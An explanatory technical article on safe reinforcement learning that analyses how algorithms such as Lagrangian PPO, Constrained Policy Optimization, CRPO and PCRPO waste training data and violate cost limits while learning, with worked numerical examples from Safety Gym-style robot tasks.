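# Sample efficiency and safety violations during reinforcement learning training

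## Reinforcement learning under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Over many trials, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, controllers for complex robots, and systems that select social media content. However, some errors made while learning do harm. For example, a robot may hit a person nearby or wreck itself. Safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that tries to limit such harm. It usually adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events, and sets a cost limit that the agent should respect.

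A safety limit reduces sample efficiency. When a change in the agent's behaviour turns out to be unsafe, the agent uses some of its later experience to undo the change. An agent that is too cautious about such changes may never try a behaviour that would have worked better. How much experience is wasted depends on exactly what the limit requires and how long old experience stays useful.

### A robot among hazards

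A standard test case comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019 (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A small robot on a flat floor has one motor for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. It has to reach a goal, a circle on the floor that moves to a new place as soon as the robot arrives. Other circles are hazards, which the robot can drive through but should avoid. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode (one run of the task), so the robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

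At each environment step, the robot reads its sensors and acts. The environment then returns a reward, mostly for getting closer to the goal, and a cost of 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is therefore the number of steps the robot spent in hazards.

The robot's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems it is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. At the start the policy is close to random, so the robot wanders and sometimes passes through hazards. The robot runs its current policy for a batch of steps, say twenty episodes' worth. The learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters to improve the policy, and the next batch begins.

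The policy gradient gives the direction of the adjustment. It is the direction along which expected total reward rises fastest, and the algorithm can estimate it from the batch alone, without a model of the floor or the motors:

∇V_r = E[ Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Here V_r is the expected total reward of an episode, E is an average over episodes, and s_t and a_t are the state (the robot's situation) and the robot's action at step t. The term ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the parameter change that makes that action more likely in that state. The advantage A is the expected total reward after that action minus the average expected from that state, so better-than-average actions become more frequent. Computing A requires a value estimate, which is a prediction of the reward still to come from a given state. A second network, called the critic, usually provides this estimate.

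When costs replace rewards, the same formula gives the direction that raises expected cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to a general class of safety requirements. Their analysis shows that the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε² to keep the sampling error of the cost estimates below ε. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many episodes, and with small batches the estimates are often too imprecise to show whether the policy is safe.

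### What the limit can require

A Markov decision process is the mathematical form of such a task: states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a cost limit b. The problem, as Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) write it in *Embedding Safety into RL*, is to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

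where V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of policy π. (Many papers discount later steps, multiplying the reward and cost at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1; their experiments often report plain totals.) With b = 25, the value that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use in *CRAX*, a newer suite of such tasks, the robot may spend 25 steps per episode in hazards on average. A policy violates the limit when its expected cost per episode exceeds b.

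An alternative to a safety limit is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each hazard step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the robot will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

Tomilin and colleagues call the limit on average cost the most widely adopted form of safety limit in the field. Its weakness is that it allows occasional episodes with very high costs. A robot that spends no time in hazards in nine episodes and 250 steps in the tenth meets a limit of 25 exactly. *Saute RL* (2022) reports a similar pattern during training for a wheeled robot on the goal task. Under one common algorithm, the average cost was 16.65 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the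 robot observes, averaged 0.22, and at least 99% of episodes had zero cost.

Stricter limits exist. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven forms, of which these four matter most here:

| The limit applies to | Condition | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[total cost] ≤ b | With b = 25, hazard steps average at most 25 per episode |
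| Chance of any unsafe state | P(at least one unsafe state) ≤ δ | With δ = 0.01, at most one episode in a hundred touches a hazard |
| Every episode | P(total cost ≤ b) = 1 | With b = 25, no episode has more than 25 hazard steps |
| Every step | P(cost at step t ≤ d) = 1 for all t | With d = 0, the robot never enters a hazard |

An algorithm designed to limit average cost can also enforce some of the other limits, but sometimes far too strictly. The chance of entering a hazard during an episode is never larger than the expected number of hazardous steps in that episode, so keeping the average below 0.01 guarantees a chance below 0.01. For example, a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of 200 and stays there for 20 steps has a chance of 0.005, which is within the limit, but an average of 0.1, which is ten times the limit.

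### A safe result and a safe route

Training produces a sequence of policies π_0, π_1, ..., π_K, and the CMDP formula does not specify which of them must respect the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, formulate two versions of the problem. The first requires only that the final policy satisfy V_c(π_K) ≤ b, so an algorithm can solve it even after running hundreds of unsafe policies during training. The second requires V_c(π_k) ≤ b for every k from 0 to K.

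In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by the second demand. They apply its strictest form, a limit on every step, and note that this is almost impossible to meet without prior knowledge. A robot that knows nothing about its surroundings can discover which movements are dangerous only by making them. Even under the milder limit on average cost, a random starting policy may violate the limit before the first update. Methods meant to guarantee safety throughout training therefore start with a safe policy or a rough model of the environment. Other methods have a weaker goal. *SHAPO* (2026), for example, requires only the final policy to meet the limit and tries to keep the cost accumulated during training low.

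Theoretical guarantees have often applied instead to the average of all the policies in the sequence, so they meet neither demand. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that the user of a robot deploys a single policy, and that the last policy can be bad even when the average is good.

### Why old data lose their value

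On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy gathered. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several passes over each batch and then discards it. Off-policy methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly.

On-policy algorithms discard old data because the expected safety cost and the policy gradient are both averages over the current policy's behaviour. The old records are still accurate. If the robot turned left in front of a hazard last week and ended up inside it, the same turn would have the same effect today. But the robot now reaches the hazard and turns left at a different rate, so the average cost over last week's batch estimates the cost of last week's policy.

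Importance weighting corrects for the difference by multiplying each record by the probability of its action under the new policy, divided by the probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy turned left or right with equal probability and the new one turns right nine times in ten. A right turn then has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a left turn 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weights multiply along a path, so ten right turns have a combined weight of about 357 and ten left turns about one ten-millionth, and a few records dominate the estimate. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider the correction impractical for robots with many joints because the resulting variance is so high.

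PPO avoids the multiplication by using the weight of one step at a time, which is sound only while the new policy stays close to the old one, within a trust region. The same condition applies when batches are reused for longer. In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) let PPO keep the batches of several recent policies. Their lower bounds on improvement contain penalty terms that the update cannot reduce, and they conclude that the policies whose batches are kept together should be close to one another.

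The drawback of off-policy methods is instability. Their critic learns from targets that contain its own predictions, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. Kim and colleagues identify this as a main cause. If the cost critic underestimates cost, an unsafe policy can appear to meet the safety limit.

A safety violation makes an on-policy learner less sample-efficient. The learner discovers that an update was unsafe by running the unsafe policy for a batch. If it then uses that batch for a recovery step, an update that only moves the policy back toward the safety limit, it has used the whole batch to return to where it was.

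### The Lagrangian method

The commonest way of handling the limit is to make the penalty for cost adjustable. The algorithm maximises

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0,

and after each batch it moves the penalty weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, in proportion to the excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (V_c(π) − b)).

The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the safety limit and shrinks while it stays under, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

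The penalty weight λ lags behind cost. Take b = 25, η = 0.01 and λ = 0 at the start, and suppose five successive policies have costs of 60, 55, 45, 35 and 25. After these policies, λ is 0.35, 0.65, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.95 respectively. It keeps rising as cost falls and is at its peak when the robot reaches the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes cost well below 25, so the robot keeps far away from hazards and collects little reward. λ starts to fall only once cost is below 25, and by the time it is low enough for the robot to pursue the goal again, it is too low to hold cost down. These swings use up training data on both violations and needless caution.

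Stooke and colleagues recognised the rule as integral control, which bases its correction on the running sum of past errors and oscillates when poorly tuned. When they trained a four-legged robot to press buttons, the cost and the multiplier λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training. The convergence proofs do not guarantee safety during training, because they assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

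Their remedy adds two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current excess and one to its rate of change. This damped the swings in their experiments. *Saute RL* later found no significant difference between this variant and the plain method, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026), which imposes several limits at once, found that only a narrow range of settings kept costs fairly steady near their limits.

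The plain method does fairly well at producing a safe final policy. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO with a Lagrangian penalty ended with an average excess cost that was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, and with 24% of its reward.

### Measuring speed and violations

Sample efficiency is how few environment steps a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. Under a safety limit, that level has to include the safety cost, or a robot that ignores hazards will appear to learn quickly. Suppose a method uses 20,000 steps per update and needs 100 useful updates to reach a given reward with cost at or below 25. If another 40 updates only bring the cost back down, the total rises from 2 million steps to 2.8 million.

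For violations during training, Milosevic and colleagues use the cost regret, which adds up the excess over all the policies:

cost regret = Σ_k max(0, V_c(π_k) − b).

Let b be 25 again, and let five successive policies have expected costs of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 25. The first exceeds the limit by 15 and the second by 5, and the others add nothing, so the cost regret is 20. If each policy ran for twenty episodes, the first two would together take about 400 more hazard steps than the limit allowed.

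Without the max in the formula, the five terms would be 15, 5, −5, −15 and 0, which sum to zero because the cautious policies cancel out the dangerous ones. Most theoretical guarantees for Lagrangian-type methods used to bound only this signed sum. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner can have a signed sum of zero while being unsafe in every second episode. They attribute this to the oscillation, which a sharper proof would not remove.

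Ray and colleagues prefer another measure, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. They argue, fairly, that a step inside a hazard counts the same whether or not the policy was within its limit. But the five policies above average exactly 25, so by this measure they would also satisfy the limit on average. Ray and colleagues concede that the measure cannot distinguish a steady run from one that oscillates wildly.

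### What a step costs

A method with high cost regret may still learn the fastest, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how hard each step is to collect and how much harm each violation does. In a fast simulator, steps are easy to collect and violations do little harm. Kim and colleagues run 1,024 copies of a simulated robot in parallel, and they accept PPO's need for fresh data where such data are easy to generate. Yang and colleagues add that an accurate simulator removes the need for safe exploration, because the virtual robot cannot hit anything real. Only the final policy has to be safe, and a wasted batch loses only computing time. Discarding data becomes a problem in slower simulations, such as those of a hand gripping an object or a humanoid touching the ground.

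On a physical robot, every training step takes time and wears the machine, and every safety violation may damage the robot or injure someone nearby. In one approach, a person watches the robot and overrides its unsafe actions, so each step also requires that person's attention.

In 2019 Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators to the real world as tasks came to involve people and systems too complex to simulate. This has not been necessary for walking robots so far. Mestres and colleagues trained whole-body skills in simulation and ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid with no further learning, and Kim and colleagues cut the simulated training time for humanoid walking from hours to minutes. The case for safety throughout training is stronger for tasks such as driving among other vehicles, where perfect simulators are rare. A policy that learned most of its skill in simulation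 still encounters situations outside its known safe region when it keeps learning on the road.

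## How Constrained Policy Optimization loses data to unsafe updates

An agent that must stay within a cost limit while learning has to predict a policy's cost before running it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) was the first general method to attempt this with neural network policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) offered a guarantee that every policy during training would nearly satisfy the limit. In practice, some policies exceed it, and CPO then uses whole batches to bring their cost back down.

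### From a batch to a new policy

CPO extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy method that raises reward as far as it can without leaving the trust region. The robot first runs its current policy π_k for a batch of steps. From the batch, the algorithm estimates the policy's cost V_c(π_k) and, with the help of two critics, the advantages A_r and A_c of each action for reward and for cost. It then looks for the policy π that solves

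maximise E[A_r(s, a)]
subject to V_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

Both expectations are over states from the batch and actions from the new policy. The factor 1/(1 − γ) converts a per-step average into a discounted total, and equals 100 when γ is 0.99. The left side of the cost condition is therefore a prediction of the new policy's cost. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ sets the size of the trust region.

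Solving this exactly for a network with thousands of parameters would take too long, so CPO solves a simpler local version. Let x be the change in the parameters, g_r and g_c the gradients of reward and cost, and c = V_c(π_k) − b the current excess over the limit, which is negative for a safe policy. H is the matrix for which ½xᵀHx approximates the KL divergence. The problem becomes

maximise g_r · x subject to c + g_c · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

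and its solution has the form

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹ (g_r − ν g_c).

The number μ scales the step to fit the trust region, and ν is a penalty weight for cost. CPO calculates a new ν from each batch, so it avoids the lag of the Lagrangian method.

Because the local version is only approximate, CPO checks the proposed step with a backtracking line search, which tries the full step and then shorter and shorter ones until one passes. In OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, CPO makes up to twenty attempts, each 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the last is 1.4% of the full step. If the current policy is within the cost limit, a candidate passes when the predicted reward does not fall, the predicted rise in cost fits within the remaining margin, and the new policy stays inside the trust region. CPO makes these predictions from the batch it has already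 collected.

Sometimes no step can work. Within the trust region, the linear approximation allows a drop in cost of at most √(2δ g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c). If the policy exceeds the limit by more than that, CPO takes a recovery step:

x = −√(2δ / (g_cᵀH⁻¹g_c)) H⁻¹ g_c.

This step ignores reward and moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers predicted cost fastest. A line search follows this step too.

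### Where the batch goes

In the earlier example of the robot among hazards, the cost limit is 25 and each batch contains 20,000 steps, or twenty episodes. Suppose one update can change the predicted cost by at most 10.

In the good case, the current policy has a cost of 20, CPO finds an update with a predicted cost of 25, and the new policy's actual cost is about 25. The batch has then improved the policy, and the only drawback of the cost condition is that it may have limited the gain in reward.

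Alternatively, every candidate may fail the line search. The rejected candidates never control the robot, so testing them takes computing time but no environment steps. The robot then runs the old policy for another 20,000 steps. The first batch has not changed the policy, although it can still be used to train the critics.

Most of this loss is avoidable. The batches collected before and after a failed search come from the same policy, so the algorithm could pool them. Twice the data would cut the sampling error by about 30% and make a usable update more likely. Pooling would introduce a slight bias, because the learner would keep the first batch only when its estimates had made the search fail. The 2017 pseudocode instead collects new episodes in every round and estimates everything from those alone. OmniSafe also discards the earlier batch. Whenever its learning algorithm reads a batch,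 the buffer's write position returns to zero, and the next batch overwrites the last one whether or not the policy has changed. The library logs which candidate passed and records a failure as 0, so users can count failed searches. "Constrained Policy Optimization" does not report how many occurred in its experiments.

The expensive case is an update that passes every test and still proves unsafe. Suppose the prediction was 25 but the new policy costs 43. The next batch reveals this. The excess is 18, more than one update can remove, so CPO uses this batch for a recovery step and makes no use of its information about reward. If the cost falls by 10 as predicted, the following batch shows a cost of 33. Now the excess is 8, and an update that reaches the limit exists again, but cost takes up most of it. A step that has to go 80% of the way to the edge of the trust region in the cost-lowering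 direction has 60% of its length left for directions that do not affect cost. (The two parts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle.)

The robot has run policies above the limit for 40,000 steps, mostly to get back to a cost of 25. The two policies exceeded the limit by 18 and 8 hazard steps per episode, so the cost regret is 26. Over twenty episodes per policy, that comes to 520 hazard steps beyond the limit. The recovery may also have reduced reward, especially under gradient conflict, when the directions that raise reward and lower cost are more than 90 degrees apart.

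### Does CPO revert to earlier policies?

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often describe this waste differently. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024) write in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* that unstable updates lead to violations, "forcing reversion to prior policies and wasting samples". Reversion could mean four things, and CPO does only two of them.

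| Possible meaning | What the learner does | In CPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the old parameters | Rejects a new policy before running it | Yes, when the line search fails |
| Restoring a saved policy | Runs the new policy, finds it unsafe and loads the earlier parameters | No |
| Undoing progress | Starts from the unsafe policy and lowers its cost with recovery steps | Yes |
| Switching to a fallback policy | Hands control to a separate policy known to be safe | No |

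The statement is right that CPO wastes samples but misleading about the cause. CPO keeps a prior policy only when the line search fails, which can happen without any violation. A violation does not restore a prior policy. Gu and colleagues' own algorithm does not restore one either. When cost is clearly above the limit, it updates the current policy to lower cost.

The difference matters for efficiency because recovery steps do not reverse the unsafe update. Their direction comes from the cost gradient at the unsafe policy, while the update went in a different direction. The policy that finally meets the limit can therefore be worse at the task than the last safe one.

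Restoring the last safe policy would avoid this, and the learner would lose only the batch that revealed the problem. If it had also saved the batch from before the bad update, it could retry immediately, but it would need a shorter step or more data, because the same batch and settings would produce the same unsafe update. CPO can neither restore the old policy nor retry the update. OmniSafe's code keeps the old parameters only during an update, so they are gone by the time the new policy proves unsafe.

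### Why accepted updates overshoot

The cost estimates are noisy. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 30, the average over twenty episodes has a standard error of about 6.7, and a policy with a true cost of 30 will appear to meet a limit of 25 in more than a fifth of batches. Achiam and colleagues also found that one common setting for estimating cost advantages greatly exaggerated the size of the cost gradient on their more complex robots, and that CPO then took unsafe steps. An exaggerated gradient makes a small correction seem enough to bring cost down, which would explain those steps.

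Even a perfect gradient estimate describes the cost only near the current policy. CPO extrapolates the cost in a straight line from there, but the real cost can curve upwards. CPO also assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. A robot that learns to cut corners will pass close to hazards it used to avoid, and the batch contains few records of what happens there.

Milosevic and colleagues also point out that the cost condition influences the update only when the policy is already close to the limit. In the example above, a policy with a cost of 14 cannot reach 25 in one update according to the linear prediction, so CPO takes the plain TRPO step, even if that step leads straight towards the hazards. Near the limit, the condition applies but leaves no margin. If more reward is available only at higher cost, the step that CPO calculates as best has a predicted cost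 of exactly 25. When the prediction errors are as likely to be positive as negative, about half of such updates will end up above the limit.

### What the worst-case bound guarantees

CPO's formal guarantee limits how far a single update can overshoot:

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ b + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. It measures how much the new policy's actions can change future cost in the worst state. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up cost over many steps. The other arises because small changes in behaviour gradually lead the robot to different states.

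With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001 ≈ 140.

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound allows more than that, so it guarantees nothing. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the bound even looser. With the same ε, the permitted excess is about 563, while the largest possible total is 200.

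A smaller trust region would tighten the bound but slow learning. If ε stayed at 0.1, reducing the excess from 140 to 5 would require lowering δ to about 0.000013, making each step 28 times shorter. The steps wouldn't actually need to be that short, because ε also shrinks as the new policy gets closer to the old one. If ε shrank in proportion to the step, a step about five times shorter would be enough. The robot would still need roughly five times as many updates to cover the same distance, each with its own batch.

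Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that penalizes moving away from the current policy and, starting from a safe policy, would keep every later policy safe. For discount factors close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the steps might be very small. They chose the trust region instead because it permits larger steps, even though its guarantee is weaker.

The bound also assumes exact expectations and an update that satisfies the cost condition, so it does not cover sampling errors or recovery steps. Even without sampling error, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit, so Milosevic and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they write that CPO guarantees safety in the limit of infinite samples. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) more accurately state in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact update has safety guarantees but the practical version may still violate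 the limit during training.

### The original experiments

Despite the weak bound, CPO did well when Achiam and colleagues first tested it on two simulated tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through the middle. For a four-legged robot called the ant, the circle had a radius of 10 and the strip was 6 wide, so the robot had to give up most of the ideal route to stay inside the strip. In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches.

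The robots were a simple point mass, the ant and a humanoid, and the tests covered every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 bombs per episode for the point mass in Gather to 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. Each batch contained 50,000 or 100,000 steps. In the ant's Circle task, a single recovery step used 100,000 steps, or 200 episodes. The point-mass results were averages over five runs and the others over ten.

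CPO held the average cost close to the limit in all five tests, and almost exactly at it in the two with the point mass. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region, used for comparison, usually ended with a safe policy but often exceeded the limit or overcorrected during training. In the ant's Circle task, the Lagrangian method's cost stayed near the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. Cost then rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. A very high initial penalty kept the point mass safe but greatly reduced its reward in some cases.

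Fixed penalties did no better. In the ant's Circle task, a robot trained with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost collected reward but ignored the limit, and one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. The second robot converged prematurely, because it settled on avoiding cost before it had discovered how to do the task.

In every test except the point mass in Gather, CPO limited the sum of the true cost and a second network's predicted probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The reported curves show this sum, which is never smaller than the true cost, so a policy that keeps it within the limit has a safety margin. Without the added probability, CPO came close to meeting the limit but stayed within it less reliably. An average over several runs can also stay near the limit while the individual runs swing above and below it. Achiam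 and colleagues did not report how many policies exceeded the limit or how many recovery steps CPO took, so their experiments cannot show how much data it wasted.

### Later comparisons

CPO has done worse in later tests. Milosevic and colleagues ran it and nine other algorithms on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Averaged over the tasks, CPO's final policies exceeded the limit. Their method, which reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, had safe final policies and a lower cost regret. They attribute the improvement to slower and less frequent oscillation around the limit.

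*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives figures for individual tasks. It trained each algorithm for 10 million steps in batches of 20,000 and reported the cost over the last fifth of training, again with five runs and a cost limit of 25. The averages below leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. In the walking tasks (Ant, Humanoid and Hopper), the robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost for moving too fast. In the others, a small robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

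| Task | Cost of CPO | Cost of PPO with a Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 |
| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| CarButton | 33.3 | 25.8 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit in four of the seven tasks, and its cost was higher than the simple Lagrangian method's in all four goal and button tasks. The difference was small in CarGoal and PointButton, where the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the ranking is the opposite of what Achiam and colleagues found in 2017. Because the figures are averages, they do not measure oscillation directly, but they show that the excess cost persisted late in training.

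Several changes in the set-up could explain the reversal. The batches were at most two fifths as large as in 2017, so the cost estimates were noisier. The goal and button tasks also have random layouts, while the geometry of Circle is fixed. And OmniSafe, which Belouadah and colleagues used, applies the limit to the plain cost, without the extra safety margin.

The library's 2023 code for CPO also differs from the published formula in a way that should increase overshoot. It compares the excess cost of a whole episode with the average cost advantage of a single step and leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an update that would add 10 to the cost under the published formula counts as adding only 0.1. The code therefore ignores cost until the policy is within about 0.1 of the limit. Just above the limit, it treats every possible update as too small to bring the policy back, so it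 takes a pure recovery step, which ignores reward. The learner then tends to alternate between these two kinds of update, which could cause oscillation even with perfect estimates. If the experiments used this code, it may explain some of CPO's poor results.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long Lagrangian and related methods, but not CPO, took to return to safety. In PointGoal, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty needed 7.1 batches on average, or about 142,000 steps. Its reward afterwards was almost the same as before the violation. The robot therefore kept its skill in that task, and the main loss was the time spent on seven batches of data from which it gained almost nothing. CPO may lose more reward during recovery because its recovery step ignores reward.

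*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids separate recovery steps by building the correction into every update. The algorithm first takes a step that improves reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy predicted to meet the cost limit, so the update problem always has a solution, even when the current policy is unsafe. But the prediction can still be wrong, and the correction can greatly reduce reward. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, this method earned a reward of 1,729 on the Ant task, compared with 3,056 for CPO, at nearly the same safety cost. In PointGoal it earned less than CPO, and its safety cost of 27.1 was still above the limit.

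## How CRPO and ESPO handle conflicting gradients

CPO wastes data when its predictions of cost are wrong. Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) does not predict cost. It measures the cost of the current policy, then improves either reward or cost in each update. Near the cost limit, these two kinds of update partly undo each other, which wastes data. Two later algorithms, PCRPO and ESPO, try to reduce this waste by combining both aims in a single update. ESPO also changes how much data the robot collects for each update.

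### CRPO's hard switch

Each round of CRPO estimates the current policy's cost from a batch of its experience. If the estimate is at most b + η, where η is a small tolerance, the next update raises reward and ignores the cost limit. Otherwise the update only lowers cost, like a recovery step in CPO. The updates can use any standard method, such as TRPO or PPO.

CRPO has no penalty weight, so it avoids the lag of the Lagrangian method. Once the estimated cost is back within the tolerance, the next update optimizes reward. The user also has no penalty learning rate to tune, and the initial policy does not have to be safe.

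Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on two small simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. Each task had two costs, and both methods used TRPO for their updates. CRPO's costs settled almost exactly at the limits, and did so sooner than the Lagrangian method's. The Lagrangian method also ended with a safe policy, but its costs were less stable and it earned less reward. These results are averages over ten runs, which can hide swings in single runs.

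CRPO also has a convergence theorem. It covers problems small enough for the policy to store a separate number for every action in every state, which a softmax function converts into probabilities (a tabular softmax policy). After T updates, the shortfall in reward and the excess cost are both at most of the order of

√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Halving the error takes four times as many updates. Each update also needs a more accurate evaluation of the policy, with a number of steps roughly proportional to T, so the total number of steps rises about sixteenfold. A second theorem extends the result to wide two-layer neural networks, with an extra error that shrinks as the network gets wider.

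The theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from those whose estimated cost was within the tolerance. The draw excludes the unsafe policies, so the theorem does not limit how unsafe the robot can be during training.

### Why the policy keeps crossing the limit

Suppose a policy has two adjustable parameters. Reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and cost falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The angle between these directions is about 127 degrees, so the gradients conflict. A small step raises reward by its dot product with the first direction and lowers cost by its dot product with the second. A step of (1, 0) therefore raises reward by 1 unit and cost by 0.6, while a step of (−0.6, 0.8) lowers cost by 1 unit and reward by 0.6.

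In this example, one unit of cost is 10 hazard steps per episode, and the limit is 25 with no tolerance. CRPO produces eight policies with costs of 22, 28, 18, 24, 30, 20, 26 and 16, then returns to a cost of 22. Three of the eight exceed the limit. With 20,000 steps per batch, 60,000 of the 160,000 steps lead to updates that ignore reward.

Over the cycle, the five reward updates gain 5 units of reward and the three cost updates lose 1.8, for an average net gain of 0.4 per update. A step of the same length along the boundary, in the direction (0.8, 0.6), would gain 0.8 and leave cost unchanged. Switching therefore halves the speed of learning in this example, even with exact estimates.

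### PCRPO's soft zone and projection

*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) describes this back-and-forth near the limit and proposes a softer switch, called PCRPO. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), a later paper on safe learning, CRPO's oscillation motivated the method. PCRPO places a soft zone around the limit b, from b + h⁻ to b + h⁺, where h⁻ ≤ 0 ≤ h⁺. Updates only lower cost when it is above the zone, only raise reward when cost is below the zone, and work on both when cost is inside it.

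If the two directions are at most 90 degrees apart, PCRPO averages them. If they conflict, it first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. With g_r for the reward gradient and d for the cost-lowering direction, the projected directions are

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · d / ‖d‖²) d
d⁺ = d − (d · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

In the example, g_r · d is −0.6 and both directions have length 1. The projected reward direction is (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48), which raises reward and leaves cost unchanged. The projected cost direction is (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8), which lowers cost and leaves reward unchanged. Their equal mix, (0.32, 0.64), raises reward by 0.32 units and lowers cost by 0.32 units.

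The position of the zone determines whether this makes the robot safer. If the zone runs from 19 to 31, reward updates happen only when cost is below 19. Each reward update adds 6 hazard steps, so the cost stays below 25. Inside the zone, each mixed update removes 3.2 hazard steps. Reward rises by about 0.56 per update on average, compared with 0.4 for CRPO, and no policy violates the limit.

If the zone runs from the limit of 25 up to 31, the average gain in reward is the same. But the mixed updates begin only after a violation, and they lower cost more slowly than CRPO's cost updates. About 65% of the policies exceed the limit, compared with 38% under CRPO. A soft zone above the limit therefore reduces the number of updates that ignore reward but leads to more violations.

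### When projection helps

In the example, projection makes the update longer but does not change its direction. The plain average of (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) is (0.2, 0.4), which points the same way as the projected update, (0.32, 0.64). The direction is always unchanged when the two gradients have the same length and are weighted equally. In that case, an algorithm that stretches every step to the edge of its trust region would make the same update with or without projection.

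Projection matters when the two gradients differ in length. If the reward gradient is (3, 0), three times as long as the cost gradient, the plain average is (1.2, 0.4), and this step raises cost by 0.4 units. The average of the projected gradients is (0.96, 1.12), which lowers cost by 0.32 units.

Both the reward and cost directions need to be projected. Gu, Sel and colleagues also tested a version that projects only the cost direction, and it had lower reward and worse safety on a task in which a humanoid stands up. With the longer reward gradient, that version gives a step of (1.5, 0.4), which raises cost by 0.58 units.

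The ESPO paper justifies projection partly by arguing that it gives a longer update than plain averaging whenever the gradients conflict, but this is not always true. If the cost gradient has length 1, the reward gradient has length 3, and the angle between them is 170 degrees, the plain average has length about 1.01 and the average of the projected gradients only about 0.35.

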